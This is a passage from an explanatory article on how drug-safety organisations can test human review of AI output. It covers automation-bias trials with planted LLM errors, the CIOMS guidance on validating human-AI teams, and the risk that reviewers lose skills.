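A second opinion from AI can also make doctors more critical of AI recommendations. In Qazi and colleagues' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors worked with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests, along with a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other LLMs. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, and it probably overstates how well the traffic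 light would work in practice. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the other LLMs had little reason to share them, but those LLMs may share the mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own.

### Testing people and AI together

CIOMS says organisations should test the human-AI team when software supports a human decision, because they cannot judge how well the two work together from the model's score or the reviewer's qualifications alone. It suggests asking whether people can readily spot errors in the output and whether the whole process works better than a fully manual one. Wu and colleagues similarly call for validating the workflow, including how AI output affects reviewers' decisions.

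CIOMS acknowledges that pharmacovigilance has little experience of such studies. It cites the example of *Validation of a Natural Language Machine Learning Model for Safety Literature Surveillance* (Park, Djelassi and colleagues, 2023). AstraZeneca tested a model that sorts scientific articles by running it alongside the human teams doing the same work. The biggest risk was a missed signal, so recall was the main measure. The model's recall was comparable to the teams', and the company accepted the model only for products where it had rigorously shown that the model was no worse than the manual process.

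This was a careful test under real conditions, and the product-by-product approval is worth copying. But the test mainly compared the model with people, so it helps to decide whether the model can replace manual sorting. It does not show how many of the model's errors a reviewer would catch.

To know whether human review works, a company has to compare the results of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight could count as successful if the team does better than the AI, or at least no worse than people working unaided. A company should want both, because the review is adding errors if the AI does better alone, and the AI is making people's work worse if they do better unaided.

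There are several reasons why few companies have done this:

- Reviewers differ in skill and in how they use the software, so a test with four people mostly measures those four. CIOMS wants the people tested to have the same qualifications as those who will do the work.
- Important errors are rare. To show reliably that a new process reduces the share of finished records with a serious error from 2% to 1%, a company would need about 2,300 cases in each group.
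- Someone has to know the right answers. If the team is supposed to do better than experts, the experts' own decisions are not good enough as an answer key.
- Experts already know past signals. A specialist who sees old reports of heart rhythm problems with cisapride will recognise the drug, whatever the AI suggests.

Planted errors help with the middle two problems, because the company knows the right answers and can decide how many errors to include. For signals, the company could disguise the drugs' names, though an expert may still recognise a drug from what it treats. A slower but sounder test would be to assign new alerts at random to reviewers with and without the AI, record their decisions, and wait for later evidence to show which alerts were real.

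### What happens to reviewers' skills

All these checks depend on people who can recognise errors, and automation changes how people learn to do that. CIOMS expects AI to take over repetitive work and make some roles obsolete. It warns that the workforce could become smaller, less diverse and less experienced, and compares this to the effects of offshoring. Some staff may also think it unfair that models trained on their past decisions now do their jobs.

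CIOMS also sees opportunities for experts to spend more time on difficult scientific questions and take on new work designing, testing and monitoring AI systems. They would need training in data science and in the weaknesses of the particular tools they use. The EU AI Act already requires organisations to ensure that staff who use AI know enough about it. However, the doctors in the first ChatGPT trial had completed 20 hours of such training and still followed wrong advice, so training does not remove the need to measure how reviewers perform.

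People also learn from routine work. A reviewer who notices that "had also just taken" leaves the antibiotic's dates unclear has probably entered hundreds of such reports herself. New staff who only approve finished records may never learn to notice such gaps. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced mammogram readers were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. But Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience in the heart recording task, so experience may protect against wrong suggestions in some tasks and not in others.

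The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload between the two periods may explain part of the fall. Nobody appears to have measured this effect in drug safety staff.

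Companies could help reviewers keep their skills by having each of them regularly process some cases from the source alone. If 40 reviewers each did one such case a week for 50 weeks, they would process 2,000 cases a year. At 51 minutes per case, the manual time implied by the GPT-4 extraction trial, this would take 1,700 hours, or roughly one full-time job. The company could also use these cases for blind review by comparing the reviewers' results with the AI's records. One case a week may not be enough to maintain a reviewer's skills, but if she started to catch fewer planted errors, the company would know that she needed more practice.
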